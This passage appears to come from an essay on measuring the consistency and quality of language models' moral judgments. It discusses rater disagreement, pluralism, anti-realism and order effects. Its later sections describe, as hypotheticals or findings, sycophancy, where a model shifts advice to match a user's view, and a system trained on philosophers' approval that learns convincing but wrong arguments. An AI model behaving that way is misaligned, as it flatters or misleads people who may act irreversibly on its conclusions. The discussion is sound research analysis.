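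They add that combining many people's judgments can produce an inconsistent standard. Suppose three people think the daughter may move her father if and only if a care home is the only way to keep him safe and his safety outweighs her promise. One thinks both conditions are met, another only the first, and the third only the second. A majority then thinks each condition is met, but a majority also concludes that she may not move him. A researcher who used majority opinion as the gold label would have an inconsistent answer key, even though each person was consistent.

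Snoswell and colleagues still want models to treat morally similar cases alike, as well as to avoid clearly unreasonable verdicts, give adequate reasons and make only reasonable mistakes. People who disagree about ethics can cooperate with someone whose responses to moral reasons they can predict. On this view, pluralism is a stronger objection to expert labels than to consistency checks.

The review is less clear about whether opposite verdicts can both be true. In some places it describes the right answer as unattainable, and in others it suggests there is often no single right answer. If a right answer exists but nobody can establish it, the two-sided bound still holds for the number of raters who accepted a false verdict, though those raters may have been reasonable.

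The philosopher Peter Winch went further in discussing people's own decisions. In Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*, Captain Vere condemns a man he considers innocent. According to *A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability*, Winch concluded that he could not have done this in Vere's place, but that neither of them had to be wrong. *Values, Reasons and Perspectives* (Thomas, 1997) also quotes Winch denying that an act becomes right for someone just because they think it is. If he was correct, two daughters in the same position could rightly make different choices. His argument is harder to apply when one daughter gets opposite advice after rewording her question, because the same person is making the decision.

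### How the question is worded

Suppose a man finds out that a colleague has been taking small sums from the office cash box. "Reporting him is permissible" and "reporting him is impermissible" contradict each other. However, "I would report him" and "I would not" can both be acceptable if reporting is permissible but not required.

If a model answers "report him" to six of ten equivalent descriptions of a case and "don't report him" to the other four, it may have made no errors, since both actions could be permissible. If it answers "permissible" to six and "impermissible" to four, at least four answers are wrong, provided the question has a right answer.

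Claims about what someone must do need more care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "she must do it" and "she must not do it" aren't a formal contradiction unless we add the principle that no act is both required and forbidden. Most philosophers who believe in genuine moral dilemmas still consider that principle basic, so a researcher can fairly safely treat this pair as inconsistent. "She must keep her promise" and "she must keep him safe" would be a worse pair, because believers in genuine dilemmas think both can be true even if she can't do both.

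In the experiment by Tennant and colleagues, the simulated user asked what to do, not what was permissible. So when reversing the order of two reasons changed the recommendation, the model may have been choosing between two permissible acts. We can't tell from their experiment how often the reversal would also have changed the model's judgment of what was permissible.

### No fact beyond people's attitudes

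Anti-realists deny that there are objective moral facts, but their view doesn't always undermine the measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* describes three main forms of anti-realism.

Noncognitivists think moral judgments don't aim at truth. A. J. Ayer compared saying "stealing money is wrong" to saying "Stealing money!!" in a disapproving tone. If he was right, a moral verdict can't be false, so the bound doesn't count false verdicts. An invented survey would still be a factual error, but other planted flaws become harder to interpret, because a noncognitivist has to explain how one expression of disapproval can follow from another.

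Error theorists think moral judgments are meant to be true but never are, much as atheists think about claims that God loves us. If they are right, "she must move him" and "she must not move him" are both untrue, so every approval of either is false. The bound still holds, but we learn nothing useful about the raters from it.

Non-objectivists think that moral facts exist but depend on us, like the price of a diamond. A diamond is worth \$1,000 only because people value it, yet someone who thinks it is worth \$50 is mistaken. If right and wrong depend on the shared attitudes of a community, the same answer is right for every rater in that community, so the bound still applies. The bound fails if each person's own standards determine what is right for them to accept, because two raters could then accept opposite verdicts and both be right.

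Reversed verdicts can reveal a fault even when several verdicts are defensible. When 70% approve the case for moving the father and 55% approve the case against it, the rates add up to 125%, so at least 25% of raters would have accepted either verdict. If each rater's standards support exactly one of the two, each of those raters would approve a verdict that conflicts with her own standards. Dropping the assumption of a shared right answer therefore lowers the bound from 55% to 25%. The calculation assumes that the arguments don't change people's standards. A rater whose standards shift with each argument could approve both verdicts without violating the standards she held at the time.

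The table shows what fault each measure can detect on each view.

| Measure | One verdict is right | Several verdicts are defensible | No fact beyond attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | A bad inference or a factual error | A bad inference or a factual error | A factual error, and a bad inference if moral claims can follow from one another |
| Expert agreement | A false verdict, if the experts are right | A verdict or argument outside the reasonable range | A conflict with the experts' standards, which the rater may not share |
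| Consistency | A false verdict | Arbitrary reasoning, if the change was irrelevant | A conflict with the standards the model claims to apply |
| Reversed verdicts | A false verdict | A false claim that only one verdict is defensible | A conflict with the rater's own standards |
| Agreement among raters | False verdicts, if raters err independently and do better than chance | Nothing definite, because the minority may be reasonable | A departure from attitudes most raters share |

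### Letting raters say that both are defensible

A yes-or-no question can make reasonable pluralists seem to contradict themselves. Suppose the researcher in the last example repeats her study and adds the option "both verdicts are defensible". The figures below are invented.

| | Read the case for moving him | Read the case against |
|---|---|---|
| Only the verdict I read is defensible | 45% | 30% |
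| Both verdicts are defensible | 25% | 25% |
| Only the opposite verdict is defensible | 30% | 45% |

The arguments changed nobody's mind. In both groups, 45% favored moving him, 30% opposed it and 25%, shown in the middle row, thought both verdicts defensible. When raters could only accept or reject, that 25% accepted whichever verdict they read, which produced the original rates of 70% and 55%. With the new option, the two-sided bound falls from 55% to 30%. The bound based on raters' own standards falls from 25% to zero, because 45% and 30% add up to less than 100%.

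A researcher can accept pluralism and still use the new bound. "Only moving him is defensible" and "only keeping him at home is defensible" can't both be true, although they can both be false. So if such claims are true or false at all, at least 30% of raters approved a false one.

The middle option needs precise wording, because a rater might choose it if she thinks reasonable people disagree or if she thinks the daughter may do either. A rater who thinks the daughter may do either should reject the verdict that moving him is impermissible, so accepting it was a mistake. The researcher should offer these as separate answers. Some raters will probably also choose the middle option to avoid thinking about the case, so a lower bound doesn't prove that the raters are more careful.

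### Who decides what is irrelevant?

Tennant and colleagues' arithmetic analogy is a reply to pluralism that doesn't depend on finding a right answer. Even if several verdicts are defensible, a model's reasoning is flawed if its verdict changes because of something morally irrelevant.

The reply is persuasive for some changes. Hardly any moral theory implies that an act becomes wrong because someone describes the survivors before the dead. But sometimes people disagree about whether a feature is morally relevant. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* lists closeness of relationship among its features, and this is one that people dispute. A strict utilitarian would say it makes no difference in itself whether the man with dementia is the daughter's father or a stranger, while someone who believes in special duties to parents would say it makes a great difference. A researcher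 who counts it as an error when the verdict changes with the relationship is siding with the utilitarian.

Tennant and colleagues also treat the user's preferred moral view as irrelevant, while Snoswell and colleagues want users to be able to steer a model within reasonable limits. If a model changes its advice to fit the user's moral view, that change could count as sycophancy in the first study and as a success in the second.

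The two positions are compatible if we distinguish a user's values from the conclusion she wants. A user who says "I care more about his safety than about my promise" gives the model a standard to apply, while one who says "I think I should move him" gives it only a verdict to agree with. Tennant and colleagues used statements of the second kind, which makes their interpretation more plausible. Still, a relativist might say that the user's conviction is evidence of the standards that determine what is right for her.

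Another way to avoid the dispute is to fix the moral theory in advance. *Incoherent by Design?* held the scenario and the moral theory constant, and found inconsistency in up to 78% of comparisons in the most extreme setting. Even if several moral theories are defensible, that doesn't justify applying one of them incoherently. However, the study used few scenarios, and its authors acknowledge that subtle features of the language could have affected the answers.

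### Breaking a tie

If two acts are equally good, choosing between them arbitrarily seems harmless. A rescuer who can't save both swimmers may save the one who looks nearer or toss a coin. Similarly, a model that follows whichever reason came last might just be breaking a tie.

That defense applies to the model's choice, but not to everything it says about that choice. If the model tells the daughter in one conversation that the danger clearly outweighs her promise, and in another that the reverse is true, at least one explanation is wrong, even if both recommendations are acceptable. Telling her that the reasons are balanced would be more accurate and would leave the choice to her.

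Arbitrary choices can also be unfair, a concern Van Nuenen and Sachdeva raise about verdicts that depend on how skillfully someone presents a story. A coin toss gives two people in the same position the same chance of a favorable verdict, but a model that favors fluent writers doesn't. The person it blames has grounds to complain even if both verdicts were defensible.

Researchers can test whether a case is a tie by adding a strong reason on one side. If the father has already caused two fires, the order of the reasons should matter much less. A weak reason wouldn't be enough, because some options may be too different to rank precisely, as Dworkin thought Picasso and Beethoven were. Tennant and colleagues found order effects even in conversations that included a relevant new fact, which is some evidence against the tie-breaking defense. But they designed each new fact to push against the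 model's first answer, so these facts may have created some close cases as well as removing others.

### Could a persuasive system settle a moral question wrongly?

These disputes would matter more if an AI system became so persuasive that people adopted its answers to open moral questions. This could happen even if the system had no bad intentions. A developer might try to improve its philosophical reasoning by rewarding the arguments that philosophers judged best. The system would then learn to produce arguments that convince philosophers but may be wrong, and people could act on a mistaken conclusion in ways they couldn't reverse.

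One proposed remedy is to penalize the model whenever people approve an argument that is provably wrong. This might make the model better at being right than at being convincing. But developers could apply the penalty only where they can prove an error, so they would have to hope that what the model learned carried over to contested moral questions.

The worry makes sense only if people can be wrong about a moral question even when they all agree. Realists accept that they can. On some non-objectivist views, though, persuading everyone would change the answer. If a system convinced everyone that a diamond was worth \$2,000, the diamond would be worth \$2,000. If morality worked the same way, the system couldn't have led everyone to the wrong answer. Non-objectivists can avoid this by tying morality to the attitudes people would have if they were well informed and nobody had manipulated them.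 Like anyone else, they can also object to persuasion that relies on false factual claims.

A pluralist has a different reason to worry, because a system could make people forget defensible alternatives without convincing them of anything false. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that language models matched people's judgments when most people agreed, but didn't reflect the range of views on divisive dilemmas and relied on a narrower set of values than people did. Prompting the models to consider more values reduced the gap substantially. A consistency check wouldn't detect this narrowing, since a model that always defended the same verdict would get a perfect score even if other verdicts were also reasonable.
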